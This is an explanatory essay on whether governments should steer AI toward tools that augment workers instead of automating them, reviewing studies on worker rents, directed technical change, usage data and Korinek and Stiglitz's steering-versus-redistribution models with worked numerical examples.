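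Chen, Hoffman and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Inclusive Work*, compared how the performance of these couriers changed after the tool arrived with how it changed for couriers without disabilities. This design, called difference-in-differences, removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general rise in orders. It assumes that the gap between the groups would otherwise have stayed the same. Before the tool, the hearing-impaired couriers received over 30 percent more bad ratings, each of which carried a fine, and earned 10 percent less per hour. They also worked longer hours and quit less often. In an interview for Hoover Institution's *AI For Hearing-Impaired Workers* (2026), Chen and Hoffman described how much of each gap the tool closed:

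| Measure | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Very late deliveries | All |
| Speed of the final stage of delivery | About three-quarters |
| Bad ratings | About two-thirds |
| Hourly pay | About one-third |

The benefits went mainly to couriers with profound hearing loss, who cannot hear even shouted speech. One would expect this if the tool works by removing the communication barrier.

Other accounts of the study give different numbers. Acemoglu and his coauthors, citing a 2025 version, date the tool to 2024 and say it closed the ratings gap entirely. Jamison (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Is Reshaping Work for Americans with Disabilities*, reports that the pay gap shrank from 8 percent to 3. The researchers' own later account is more modest, and an update of the paper is pending. In every version, the couriers gained.

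Someone could have predicted this gain. Chen spent a few days working alongside the couriers and saw that the trouble arose at the customer's door. The tool removed that obstacle without changing the rest of the job. But a machine now makes the phone call, so a rule against funding automation might have excluded the tool.

But the platform didn't need a subsidy. The tool made these couriers more profitable, and the rival platform soon introduced its own. Hoffman thinks the best policy here may have been for government to do relatively little, though the case for intervention might be stronger for rarer disabilities, which give a company less reason to invest. This is a problem for steering, because companies may act on their own when the benefit to workers is easy to foresee and profitable. Public money would matter more where the benefit is uncertain or goes to someone other than the employer.

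### What researchers can measure

Before 2025, most research on AI assistance measured who became more productive. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied a software company's call center where an AI system suggested replies to agents in real time. New and less productive agents improved substantially, while the best agents gained little or nothing. The Brookings paper counts this as a Turing Transformation because the software supplied a skill that only the best agents had. Brynjolfsson's essay gives the same kind of system as an example of augmentation. Both descriptions fit, but we can't tell from either whether the company later hired more or fewer agents, or what happened to the best agents' pay.

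Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023 to study when a person working with AI does better than either alone. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better. Adding a person tended to improve results where people had outperformed the AI, and to worsen them where the AI was ahead. The systems tested are now old, but the pattern suggests that a tool can stop benefiting from human help as it improves. Employers may therefore not keep the people, even if people and AI work well together today.

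Anthropic classifies conversations with its model Claude as augmented if the user learns, gets feedback or works on a task with the AI, and as automated if the user mostly delegates. Anthropic (2026) found that 52 percent of conversations on its chat service in November 2025 were augmented and 45 percent automated, whereas automation had been ahead in its previous report. Augmentation had reached 53 percent by February 2026, according to PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening*. Anthropic also found that automation was dominant in traffic from businesses that connect Claude directly to their own software.

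Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) shows that how much people delegate to Claude depends partly on the product they use. It rates, on a scale from 1 to 5, how many decisions users leave to Claude. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, which carries out long tasks with little supervision, than in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's other product for longer tasks. About two-thirds of the difference arose because people delegated more of the same task in Claude Code. Producing a blog post typically took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and Cowork but one prompt in Claude Code. People still delegated more in Claude Code when the products ran the same model.

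None of this measures labor demand. When a shop owner spends an hour refining a logo with Claude, the conversation counts as augmented even if the owner would otherwise have hired a designer. Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 Claude users, and those who delegated the most were the most optimistic about their pay and job security. But about 30 percent of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4 percent of US workers, and people who have already lost work to AI may not use Claude often.

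Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found more direct evidence in payroll records from ADP, the largest US payroll processor. In the August 2025 version of their paper, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13 percent since late 2022 relative to less exposed occupations, after they accounted for shocks to individual firms. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people used AI mainly to automate, and employment held up better where they used it mainly to augment their work. This suggests that the distinction between automation and augmentation is related to employment, even though it is hard to apply to a single tool.

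But the researchers separated the two groups partly by using Anthropic's usage data. An occupation's classification could change when its workers switch from a chat window to Claude Code, even if their work stays the same. Other changes since 2022 may also have affected the two groups differently. The study can identify occupations where young people have lost ground, but not which tool a government should have funded three years earlier.

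### Can steering do without forecasts?

One reply is to judge a tool by how employers use it, whatever kind of tool it is. This works well for Empowerment Companion and Flex. A funder could require that workers be able to override the software, or forbid the employer to use the software's records to dismiss people. The difference between Claude Code and chat also suggests that a product's design changes how much people delegate. But a tool used well in one workplace can still harm workers elsewhere. A hospital might treat its nurses and doctors well while its diagnostic software lowers doctors' pay across the country. An employer may also change how it uses a tool after the grant ends.

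Governments could instead support many tools, measure the results and drop those that fail. This requires much less foresight, and the courier study shows that it can work when an employer records every delivery and has a natural comparison group. Few employers have such data, and fewer share them. Measurement is also slow. The couriers' tool arrived in 2022, and researchers were still revising their estimates in 2026, by which time AI had improved greatly. The most serious problem is that a study of a company's current staff leaves out the people the company stopped hiring. A useful evaluation would have to follow hiring and pay outside the company, as payroll studies do. Its results would usually come too late to guide the first round of funding, but they would still help with the second.

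Acemoglu and colleagues concede that it is "challenging to target human-complementary work in the abstract" and propose targeting sectors instead. They favor health care and education, which accounted for about 18 and 6 percent of US GDP in 2023. Teachers and medical workers make decisions about individual people, and productivity in both sectors has grown slowly, so better tools could do a lot of good. An official needs to know much less to decide that nurses could use better information than to predict which software company will create a new occupation.

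Still, choosing a sector leaves most of the original question open. Diagnostic software in health care could help nurses at doctors' expense, and schools can still choose software that replaces teachers over software that helps them. But the sector approach does provide a buyer, often a public one, who knows the work and can write terms on staffing and use into the contract. The forecast then only has to cover what a particular hospital or school will do with the time it saves, and the buyer has some control over that.

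## Why might companies automate too much on their own?

Companies may adopt helpful tools without a subsidy, as the delivery platform in China did, so advocates of steering have to show that employers' own choices leave everyone else worse off. Gans compares the problem with fossil fuels, which economists judged harmful because their price left out the cost of pollution. He thinks advocates of pro-worker AI must also say which cost the market leaves out. Their most precise answer is the pay a worker loses when a machine takes over a good job.

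### Losing a good job to a mediocre machine

Suppose a worker earns $30 an hour and could earn $20 in the next best job, while a machine can do the work for $25. If the employer buys the machine, the employer gains $5 and the worker loses $10. Society as a whole loses $5, because a $25 machine has freed up labor worth $20 elsewhere. The worker's $10 is a worker rent, the part of a wage that exceeds what the worker could earn in the next best job. The employer counts this rent as a saving, but for society it is only a transfer of income.

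A cheaper machine gives a different result:

| Machine's cost per hour | Employer gains | Worker loses | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | $5 | $10 | Loses $5 |
| $20 | $10 | $10 | Breaks even |
| $10 | $20 | $10 | Gains $10 |

This all assumes that the worker finds the $20 job. A worker who stays unemployed loses the full $30, and society's loss from the $25 machine rises to $25, not counting the value of the worker's free time.

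The worker could offer to stay for $24, which would suit both sides better than using the machine. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, therefore have to assume that something keeps the wage up, such as a union contract, a licensing rule, or the employer's own policy of paying above the going rate to motivate people. They acknowledge that the waste disappears if employers and workers bargain efficiently over pay and jobs together. They also exclude extra pay for scarce skills or for dangerous and unpleasant work. Automating a dangerous job can be efficient even if the job pays well, because it spares someone the danger.

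Getting rid of overpaid jobs could make an economy less productive. An employer who has to pay $30 an hour hires only as long as another hour of work brings in at least $30. The well-paid jobs are therefore more productive than the $20 jobs that displaced workers move into, and there were already too few well-paid jobs.

### Did firms automate the jobs with high rents?

Acemoglu and Restrepo looked for this pattern in US data from 1980 to 2016. They divided workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, ethnicity and immigrant status. They estimated how much robots, specialized machinery and software had reduced labor's share of income in each of 49 industries, then assigned the lost tasks to groups based on who had been doing routine work. Groups in the middle and lower middle of the pay scale had lost 15 to 20 percent of their tasks.

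If firms automate jobs with high rents, the workers who had the better jobs in their group should lose the most. For every 10 percentage points of tasks a group lost, wages fell by about 16 percent in the lower part of the group and by 25 to 30 percent between the 70th and 90th percentiles. At the very top, wages fell about as little as at the bottom, perhaps because machines could not yet do some of the best-paid jobs.

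The economists also checked whether these groups had moved out of jobs with high rents. Nobody can observe a rent directly, so they used indirect measures, such as how much pay people lost after a layoff and how rarely they quit. Quit rates are useful because people tend to stay in a job that pays more than they could get elsewhere, but have no such reason to stay in one that pays extra only because it is unpleasant. By these measures, the jobs lost to automation had paid between 19 and 45 percent more than the workers could earn elsewhere, with a central estimate of about 35 percent.

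The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the study in May 2026. Acemoglu told MIT News that many managers might be happy to lose 1 percent of productivity if profits rose (Dizikes, 2026). But the results do not require managers to want to weaken workers, because a manager who simply compares $30 with $25 will buy the machine.

Acemoglu and his colleagues on the pro-worker paper suspect that some managers do have that wish. They suggest that a company in conflict with its union may automate to depend on it less, and that a company whose specialists are essential to a hit product may try to make them replaceable. Monitoring software can serve the same purpose without replacing anyone, because a firm that can watch its staff constantly has less need to motivate them with good pay. These motives are plausible, but the data on 500 groups cannot distinguish them from ordinary cost-cutting.

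### How much productivity did it cost?

According to Acemoglu and Restrepo, automation explains 52 percent of the growth in wage inequality between groups from 1980 to 2016, and lost rents account for about a fifth of that. They estimate that lower costs from automation would have raised US productivity by 3 percent over the period, but that workers moving into less productive jobs offset 60 to 90 percent of the gain. Overall productivity, measured as output per unit of labor and capital combined, rose about 30 percent in those years. If they are right, nearly all of that came from technologies other than automation.

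A simplified version of their calculation shows what the result depends on. Let *r* be the rent as a fraction of what the worker could earn elsewhere, and *c* the employer's saving as a fraction of the old wage. For every dollar the worker could earn elsewhere, the old job paid 1 + *r*, so the employer saves *c* × (1 + *r*) and the worker loses *r*. This gives:

share of the gain offset = *r* / (*c* × (1 + *r*))

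In the illustration, *r* is 0.5 and *c* is one-sixth, so the worker's loss is twice the employer's gain. With the economists' values of 0.35 and 0.30, the loss offsets about 86 percent of the gain. Their full estimate, which also accounts for displaced workers competing with others, is 90 percent.

They estimated the rent but assumed the 30 percent saving, which comes from research on industrial robots. They applied it to every kind of automation because they had no figures for the rest. If the true saving were 60 percent, lost rents would offset only about 43 percent of the gain. If it were below about 26 percent, automation would have made the economy less productive. The evidence that firms automated jobs with high rents is therefore much stronger than the estimate of the effect on productivity.

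By the same arithmetic, AI software that does a job for a tenth of the wage will raise productivity even if the worker had a large rent, though the worker still loses that rent. The rent argument is strongest against so-so automation, where the saving is small. It also rests on evidence from a period when machines mostly took over routine work. There is some sign in the data that workers lost more in rents early on, which would make sense if firms automated the jobs with the highest rents first. But Acemoglu and Restrepo found similar rents in the jobs that college graduates lost, so professional work is not obviously exempt.

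### Does the market invent the wrong things?

Employers' choices also influence what inventors work on. Directed technical change is the theory that prices, taxes and other incentives decide which kinds of technology people invent. Acemoglu (2023), in *Distorted Innovation*, uses it to work out when a market will choose the wrong direction, and gives five possible reasons:

- A technology harms outsiders, as fossil fuels do.
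- It earns unusually high profit margins, which attract more research than its benefits justify.
- Researchers prefer it because it brings prestige.
- It increases inequality, which society may care about but investors have no reason to consider.
- Inventors crowd into one approach and neglect a better or more varied set.

He tries to measure only profit margins and harm to outsiders, because a government could correct these without guessing which inventions will succeed. For automation he assumes equal margins, which leaves only the harm, and that harm is again the worker's lost rent. He puts it at 7 percent, based partly on research showing that people who lose a job typically end up earning about 15 percent less. The paper therefore extends the rent argument from buying machines to inventing them, but gives no independent evidence of a second failure.

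It does add an estimate of path dependence, the tendency of past advances in a field to make further advances there easier. In the model, path dependence does not make the market choose wrongly by itself, but it magnifies any other error. The distortion is the ratio of automation technology to technology that makes workers more productive, with the socially best ratio divided by the market's:

(1 − 0.07)^2.8 ≈ 0.82

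The best ratio is therefore 18 percent below the market ratio. The exponent combines path dependence with how easily producers can switch between the two kinds of technology. Acemoglu estimated both from patents in 66 countries between 1986 and 2015. The estimates rely on aging populations, which gave some countries more reason to automate. Without path dependence, the exponent would be about 1.7, and the gap would shrink from 18 percent to 12 percent.

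Stronger path dependence could trap all research in the worse field. In the model, this can happen when a combined measure of path dependence and ease of switching exceeds 1, and the estimate for automation is 0.4. This evidence suggests that the market for industrial automation puts too much research into one field, but that research is not trapped there. AI could differ, because a few companies dominate it and the patents studied predate current AI models.

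The cost of excess automation is modest. Acemoglu estimates it at about 1 percent of consumption, or 0.2 percent if only half of workers earn rents, while some alternative data give 2 to 3 percent. He urges "ample caution" with all these figures. One percent of consumption is still a lot of money, but a policy that reduced growth even slightly could cost more within a few years.

### What AI companies sell

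Acemoglu and colleagues think AI companies are especially likely to keep developing the kinds of technology they already make. The leading companies have built their expertise and sales around automation software for large employers, and tools that make workers more necessary could compete with those products. Start-ups build on these companies' platforms and often sell to them, so they face similar incentives. This is one reason the economists want stricter antitrust enforcement. Tools that create new work may also take years to develop, while automation software is ready to sell.

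At a panel described in MIT Sloan's *Pro-worker AI doesn’t just happen. Companies need to act*, Acemoglu added that a good assistant for electricians or nurses needs reliable data from their own trade, which general-purpose models lack. This may well be true, but it does not establish a market failure. If expert data are expensive to collect, helpful tools are expensive to make, and a public program would have to pay the same costs.

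The argument about business models also needs a reason why nobody else serves the customers these companies neglect. The economists admit they would expect the market to correct itself in the long run if helpful tools were the better product. They add that workers sometimes resist tools that require them to learn new skills, which could discourage developers from making them, whatever their business model.

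### The Turing Trap

Another explanation is that many AI researchers have the wrong goal. They want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." At the MIT panel, Acemoglu called this ambition "the enemy of pro-worker AI." *The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) traces it to Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to test a machine by whether its answers could pass for a person's.

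He argues that researchers, managers and policymakers all find automation too attractive. Philosophers listed things computers would never do, and researchers spent decades proving them wrong. Copying a human skill also makes a good project for a graduate student, because people have already shown that the task is possible and useful. Managers can swap a machine into one task without redesigning the rest of the business, and can easily measure the result. Labor is usually a company's largest cost, and many investors like companies that can grow without hiring. Policymakers add to the incentive to automate by taxing labor more heavily than equipment.

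Brynjolfsson believes that this focus wastes opportunities. He imagines that Daedalus, an inventor in Greek myth, had automated every job in ancient Greece, from herding sheep to repairing carts. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure, but no modern medicine or anything else not yet invented. Most of the value created since then has come from new goods and services, so he expects tools that let people do new things to be worth more than tools that copy what people already do.

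The trap Brynjolfsson describes is that people lose the power to improve their situation once companies no longer need them. A worker's know-how cannot be separated from the worker, so an employer who depends on it has to offer good pay and some say in decisions. Once the know-how is in software, a company can own it, copy it and do without the worker. Brynjolfsson argues that replaceable workers lose political as well as economic bargaining power, because wealth tends to bring political influence. A fully automated economy could in principle share its income widely, but people whom nobody needed would struggle to stop the owners from ending the sharing. He sees a precedent in free trade, whose winners were supposed to compensate the losers and mostly did not.

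This is a reason to worry about automation even when it makes the economy more productive. An employer who replaces a worker weakens the position of other workers but does not bear that loss, so the loss could be an example of what Gans is asking for. But the essay doesn't estimate how much bargaining power automation has removed, and without an estimate it is hard to weigh the loss against cheaper goods.

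Brynjolfsson also points out that unemployment harms families and neighborhoods as well as the person who loses the job, and that employers can ignore this wider harm. He adds that a company that trains its workers may lose them to a competitor. He estimates that each dollar spent on machine learning may require nine dollars of investment in people's skills and other intangibles. He uses this to argue for public support of training, but it also affects which tools companies buy. An assistant that works only with skilled users is a riskier purchase than software that doesn't need them, because workers may leave after the company trains them.

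His claim that augmentation creates more value is harder to use as evidence of a market failure, because investors should be eager to fund augmentation if it does. He replies that the standard proof that markets work well does not cover inventions or harm to outsiders. This shows that markets can fail, but not that they produce too much automation.

It is also unclear whether the pursuit of AGI has come at the expense of helpful tools. Schneider Electric's assistant for electricians and the Empowerment Companion for custodians both run on large language models, the technology at the center of that pursuit. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) makes a more specific complaint about how benchmarks, leaderboards and publication norms shape AI research. A benchmark that scores a model working alone gives developers little reason to make it work well with people. The paper proposes measuring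 how much people and AI achieve together, which would not require anyone to give up on AGI.

### If helpful tools are profitable, why would firms ignore them?

Gans, in *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, disputes two assumptions he finds in *Power and Progress*: that AI will bring only small gains in productivity, and that companies take a short-term view of what workers contribute. He argues that adopting AI is so disruptive that companies do it only where the gain is large, and he sees no evidence that they are short-sighted about workers. Hospitals, for instance, kept hiring radiologists after AI experts predicted that radiologists would no longer be needed.

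The point about large gains is serious, because lost rents matter much less to productivity when the saving is big. The point about short-termism does not affect the rent argument, since even a patient employer would replace a $30 worker with a $25 machine. Gans also says he remains worried about how political and business institutions make these choices.

He later criticized the pro-worker paper's policies for having no obvious connection to any particular failure. Worker rents, for example, might justify discouraging automation where pay is well above what workers could earn elsewhere, but they do not explain why the government should fund classroom software. A wage cut could also remove the inefficiency that rents create. If the wage in the illustration fell from $30 to $20, the employer would not buy the $25 machine, but the worker would still lose $10. Preferring a solution that protects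 the worker therefore requires a further judgment about fairness.

Acemoglu and colleagues agree that firms should want tools that make workers more productive. They read the evidence as showing that firms are not taking this opportunity, but they call that evidence "anecdotal" and say that no authoritative estimates exist. They also list explanations that involve no market failure. Helpful tools may be technically difficult or less profitable than automation, or companies may expect AGI to make such tools obsolete within a few years. They doubt that these explanations are sufficient, but they cannot rule out the possibility.

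Data on how people use AI do not settle whether companies automate too much. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) found that automation made up 77 percent of the traffic from businesses' own software. *The AI Skills Shift* (2026) also draws on Anthropic's data, but classifies 78.7 percent of 3,364 task-level patterns as augmentation. That count may not reflect how much businesses use AI for each task, and neither figure shows where developers are investing.

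*Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) comes closer. Its researchers asked workers which tasks they wanted AI to take over and experts which ones AI could do. They matched these tasks with companies funded by Y Combinator, a well-known start-up investor, up to April 2025. The companies were spread fairly evenly across the tasks, with no concentration on those that workers wanted to hand over. This suggests that investors pay little attention to workers' wishes, but not that they prefer to fund what workers oppose. The researchers also counted companies rather than dollars, and somebody may still earn a living from a task that workers are glad to lose.

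### Which failures have the best support?

The argument about worker rents has the strongest support. The theory identifies a specific cost that companies don't bear, and several different measures indicate that US firms automated jobs in which workers had more to lose. Path dependence has the next strongest support. It appears in patent data, but it does harm only by magnifying another distortion, and the estimates come from older kinds of automation. The difficulty of keeping trained workers is a good reason to expect companies to invest too little in skills, but its effect on their choice between kinds of AI is still a conjecture. AI companies' business models and the appeal of AGI create real incentives, but nobody has shown how much these change what developers build. The loss of bargaining power could be the most serious problem, but it is the hardest to test before it happens.

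## When is steering technology better than redistributing income?

Worker rents can lead companies to buy machines that make the economy poorer, which is a reason to steer technology even for someone who cares only about total output. But AI may displace workers while making the economy richer. In that case, many economists would let companies use whatever technology is most productive and redistribute the gains through taxes and transfers.

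*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models an economy with two groups of workers. AI raises the pay of the group whose skills complement it and lowers the pay of the group it can replace. Total income rises, so a tax on the first group can pay for a subsidy that leaves both better off. The model assumes that people work the same amount whatever the tax rate, so the transfer costs nothing and doesn't change which technologies firms adopt. Real transfers have costs, and the choice between steering and redistribution depends largely on how high those costs are.

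### Produce first, share later

A government that could move money between people without losing any would want the economy to produce as much as possible to share. Diamond and Mirrlees (1971) proved in *Optimal Taxation and Public Production I* that even a government that has to rely on ordinary taxes, which distort what people buy and how much they work, should often keep production efficient. Production is efficient when the economy cannot make more of one good without making less of another.

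Diamond and Mirrlees argued by contradiction. Suppose the government has set the best taxes it can and production is still inefficient, so the economy could make a little more of everything. The government could then lower the price of electricity, which households buy but never sell. Some households would gain, none would lose, and the economy could meet the extra demand. The original taxes were therefore not the best ones. The proof needs at least one such good, or a payment the government can make to everybody. Without either, they could construct exceptions, such as an economy of two people in which one sells whatever the other buys, so any price change hurts somebody.

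It follows that governments shouldn't tax goods that firms sell to each other. Such a tax ends up in the price of the final product. The government could raise the same money by taxing the final product, without pushing firms toward worse methods of production. Firms buy robots and business software from other firms, so the theorem appears to rule out taxes on these goods.

The theorem depends on strong assumptions. Firms must be competitive, and the government must collect any pure profits. The government must also be able to tax every good at any rate it chooses, with each kind of labor counted as a separate good. If AI cut translators' pay in half, for example, the government would need to be able to lower taxes on translation alone. An ordinary income tax can't do that, because it treats $40,000 earned by translating the same as $40,000 earned by plumbing. Stiglitz (2019) calls the theorem's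 conditions "very restrictive." When they don't hold, changing technology may help people whom the tax system can't single out. Costinot and Werning (2023), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, use this reasoning to derive formulas for taxing technology.

The answer also depends on whether markets are competitive. When workers earn rents, meaning pay above what they could get elsewhere, a firm can save money by automating even if the automation is wasteful for the economy as a whole. Even a government that could redistribute income without reducing output would want to steer technology in that case. It has to choose between steering and redistribution only when the technology that is worse for workers produces more.

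### Three ways to choose a technology

In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) study that harder case by comparing a free market with two imaginary governments, which economists call social planners. Both planners want to maximize total well-being, but one can transfer income freely and the other can only choose the technology.

Suppose an economy has one worker and one owner of machines. With an AI assistant, each earns $50. With a robot, the worker earns $30 and the owner $80. Suppose also that well-being is the logarithm of income, so an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income, and that both people count equally. Total well-being is then higher whenever the product of the two incomes is higher, so we can compare the two technologies by comparing those products.

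- The planner with free transfers chooses the robot, because $110 is more than $100, and gives each person $55. The product is 3,025.
- The free market also chooses the robot, because competing firms use the most productive technology. But the worker keeps $30 and the owner $80, for a product of 2,400.
- The planner who can only choose the technology prefers the assistant, because 50 × 50 is 2,500.

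In Korinek and Stiglitz's argument, the market produces as much as possible and nobody could gain without somebody else losing, so it has not failed in the usual sense. Their case for steering depends only on a concern for how income is distributed and some obstacle to redistributing it. It therefore doesn't require a cost that the market leaves out, which Gans wanted advocates of steering to identify.

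### How leaky do transfers have to be?

Real governments are somewhere between the two planners. They can redistribute, but taxes discourage some work and investment, and running the programs costs money. Suppose the owner in the illustration gives up *t* dollars and a share *k* of it reaches the worker. With the robot, the planner then chooses *t* to maximize

(30 + *kt*) × (80 − *t*)

The best transfer is *t* = 40 − 15/*k*, which gives a product of (40*k* + 15)²/*k*. This product equals the assistant's 2,500 when *k* is 0.5625, so the assistant is the better choice when more than about 44 percent of each transferred dollar is lost.

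| Share of each dollar lost | Worker's income with robot | Owner's income with robot | Better technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $55 | $55 | Robot |
| 20 percent | $47 | $59 | Robot |
| 40 percent | $39 | $65 | Robot, narrowly |
| 50 percent | $35 | $70 | Assistant |
| Transfers impossible | $30 | $80 | Assistant |

The worker would prefer the assistant at a much lower rate of loss than the planner would. Once more than 12.5 percent is lost, the planner's preferred transfer leaves the worker with less than the $50 the assistant would have provided. At a loss of 40 percent, the planner still picks the robot, although the worker ends up $11 worse off, because the owner's gain just outweighs the worker's loss. A union could therefore favor the assistant and a finance ministry the robot, even if they agree on every number in the table.

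Steering also wastes money. Choosing the assistant costs the owner $30 but gives the worker only $20, so a third of what the owner gives up is lost output. If transfers waste less than a third, the government can choose the robot and leave both people with more than $50. Korinek and Stiglitz made the general point in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications* (2017) that technological progress can make everybody better off if redistribution is cheap enough, but compensating the losers may be impossible if it costs too much.

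The 44 percent also depends on how much more a dollar is worth to a poor person than to a rich one. If a dollar's value fell with the square of income instead of in proportion to income, the assistant would be the better choice at a loss of about 37 percent. If a dollar were worth the same to everybody, the robot would always be the better choice.

In the 2025 version of *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz let the cost of transfers rise with their size. If transfers cost nothing, the best technology is again the most productive one. Otherwise the planner combines transfers with steering, because the first dollars of redistribution and the first steps away from the most productive technology usually do the least damage.

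The papers contain few estimates of how much output is lost when governments redistribute income. Korinek, in *Designing Policy to Steer Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, cites an estimate that paying every US adult $10,000 a year would cost about $2.5 trillion, well over half the federal budget at the time. But that is the total paid out, and many recipients would return their payment in taxes. The relevant loss is the fall in output caused by the higher taxes and the payments, and it could be far smaller than $2.5 trillion.

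Politics may be the bigger obstacle. Korinek and Stiglitz's 2022 slides on the paper cite both incentives and politics as reasons large-scale redistribution may be impossible. But a tax on technology has to pass the same legislature, and the owners who would resist a transfer have as much reason to resist the tax. Comparing imperfect transfers with perfect steering would therefore overstate the benefits of steering.

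### The tax that would steer technology

Governments rarely choose between two complete technologies. More often they might push companies a little further in one direction, so the 2021 version of *Steering Technological Progress* describes technology by a parameter *A*, which could be the share of tasks that firms automate. If the planner cannot transfer income, the best tax on each unit of *A* is

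τ = −F_ℓA · E{ℓ^i [u′(c^i) − E u′(c^i)]}

The 2025 version contains the same formula. Its symbols mean the following:

- τ is the tax per unit of *A*. A negative value is a subsidy.
- F is total output and ℓ stands for the factors of production, such as different kinds of labor and machines. F_ℓA is the change in what each factor earns when *A* rises by one unit.
- ℓ^i is how much of each factor person *i* owns.
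- c^i is what person *i* consumes, and u′(c^i) is the value to that person of one more dollar.
- E is the average over everybody, using the planner's weights.

The dot means multiplying the two terms for each factor and adding up the results. The term in square brackets compares the value of a dollar to one person with its average value, so it is positive for people who need money more than average. The planner therefore subsidizes technology that raises earnings from what poorer people own, usually their labor, and taxes technology that mostly raises earnings from what richer people own.

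Suppose a worker has $25 and an owner has $100. One more unit of automation would lower the worker's income by $1 and raise the owner's by $4. Output would grow by $3, so firms would go ahead. But with logarithmic well-being, a dollar is worth four times as much to the worker, so the owner's gain in well-being only offsets the worker's loss, and the planner would stop. A tax of $3 per unit would make firms stop at the same point.

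The formula gives the same answer. A dollar is worth 1/25 = 0.04 to the worker and 1/100 = 0.01 to the owner, or 0.025 on average. With equal weights, the averaged term is ½ × (0.04 − 0.025) = 0.0075 for labor and −0.0075 for machines. So

τ = −[(−1) × 0.0075 + 4 × (−0.0075)] = 0.0375

This is in units of well-being per person. Dividing by 0.025 and multiplying by two people converts it to $3.

Korinek and Stiglitz also apply the model to automation. Output is highest when the share of automated tasks equals capital's share of the economy's resources, and competitive firms choose that level. A planner who gives workers more weight automates less. For example, if capital makes up 60 percent of resources and labor 40 percent, again with logarithmic well-being and equal weights, firms automate 60 percent of tasks and the planner automates about 55 percent. Under the planner's choice, output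 is only 0.5 percent lower, but workers' income is 12 percent higher and owners' income is 9 percent lower.

Steering reduces output so little in this example because the planner chooses a technology close to the most productive one. Near that point, small changes hardly affect output, just as the ground near the top of a hill is almost flat, but they can still shift income from owners to workers. If transfers are impossible, a little steering is therefore almost always worthwhile in the model.

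The result is weaker outside the model, which holds the amount of capital fixed. In practice, owners whose returns fell by 9 percent would probably invest less over time, and workers would lose some of their gain. The model also assumes that the planner knows exactly how each technology affects each kind of pay. Real officials would struggle to estimate how much a new AI tool would change wages (F_ℓA), while a tax authority only needs to know people's incomes to redistribute them. That is a strong practical argument for redistribution, even where steering would be better in theory.

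Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledge that it is hard for officials to predict whom an invention will help. They suggest that inventors may know more about this, and that governments could promise in advance to tax or reward inventions once their effects are clear. Officials would then not need to forecast those effects, but inventors would have to believe that a later government would keep the promise.

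An extension of the formula also includes prices, since a technology can help poor people by making what they buy cheaper, even if it doesn't raise their wages. Automating food production might therefore deserve a subsidy if poor households spend much of their income on food and few of them work in producing it.

### Why better machines can raise wages more than better workers

Korinek and Stiglitz find that a planner who wants higher wages may favor capital-augmenting progress over inventions that make workers more productive. Capital-augmenting progress makes machines better at what they already do.

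A restaurant needs both cooks and ovens. If its ovens become twice as fast, it runs short of cooks and will pay more for them, but if its cooks become twice as fast, it runs short of ovens and an extra cook is worth less than before. This happens when labor and capital are complements, meaning that firms cannot easily replace one with the other. Formally, the elasticity of substitution between them is below 1.

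The following illustration uses the same kind of production function as the 2021 version, with an elasticity of 0.5 and fixed amounts of labor and capital:

| | Total output | Workers' income | Owners' income |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Machines become twice as effective | 133 | 89 | 44 |
| Workers become twice as effective | 133 | 44 | 89 |

Both inventions raise output by a third, but workers gain only from the better machines. The difference is smaller with Acemoglu and Restrepo's preferred elasticity of 0.8 and a labor share of 0.6. An invention that raises output by 1 percent then raises wages by 1.25 percent if it augments capital, as the better machines do, and by about 0.83 percent if it augments labor.

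This creates a problem for Korinek and Stiglitz's examples. In the 2021 version, they call intelligent assistants, such as augmented-reality devices that guide factory workers, labor-friendly, but also classify them as labor-augmenting. By the paper's own result, these assistants may do less for wages than faster computer chips, its example of capital-augmenting progress. Korinek and Stiglitz accept that the effect on workers depends on the elasticity, and think ride-hailing may have made drivers more productive while lowering their pay.

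The result is still a poor reason to subsidize better AI in general, because it applies to machines that improve at their existing tasks. A better AI model usually also automates new tasks, which can lower wages. And if firms can easily replace workers with machines (an elasticity of substitution above 1), the result reverses and the planner should favor labor-augmenting progress. This reversal becomes more likely as AI becomes able to do more human work.

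### When labor loses its value

Korinek and Stiglitz find that steering becomes more useful as technology makes labor less valuable, but only up to a threshold. Beyond it, the benefits of steering shrink and redistribution should take over.

Falling demand for labor both strengthens and weakens the case for steering. As wages fall, workers become poorer, so each dollar that steering adds to their pay is worth more, and replacing their lost wages with transfers becomes more expensive. But as employers need less human work, the choice of technology affects workers' pay less. If labor eventually has no market value, no technology tax can raise wages.

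Suppose steering raises a worker's wage by 10 percent, and the worker also receives $10,000 in transfers. Suppose too that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the square of a person's income. The last column shows the value of the raise, in units of what a dollar is worth to someone with an income of $60,000.

| Wage | Total income | Raise from steering | Relative value of a dollar | Benefit of steering |
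|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $60,000 | $5,000 | 1 | $5,000 |
| $10,000 | $20,000 | $1,000 | 9 | $9,000 |
| $1,000 | $11,000 | $100 | 30 | $3,000 |

The benefit nearly doubles as the wage falls from $50,000 to $10,000, even though the raise is much smaller. At a wage of $1,000, a 10 percent raise is too small to matter much, and an extra $1,000 in transfers would help the worker ten times as much. The turning point in this example comes when the wage equals the transfer. Other assumptions would move it earlier or later, and the 2025 version defines the threshold with an equation but gives no wage or date for it. A government therefore can't use the model to tell which side of the threshold it is on.

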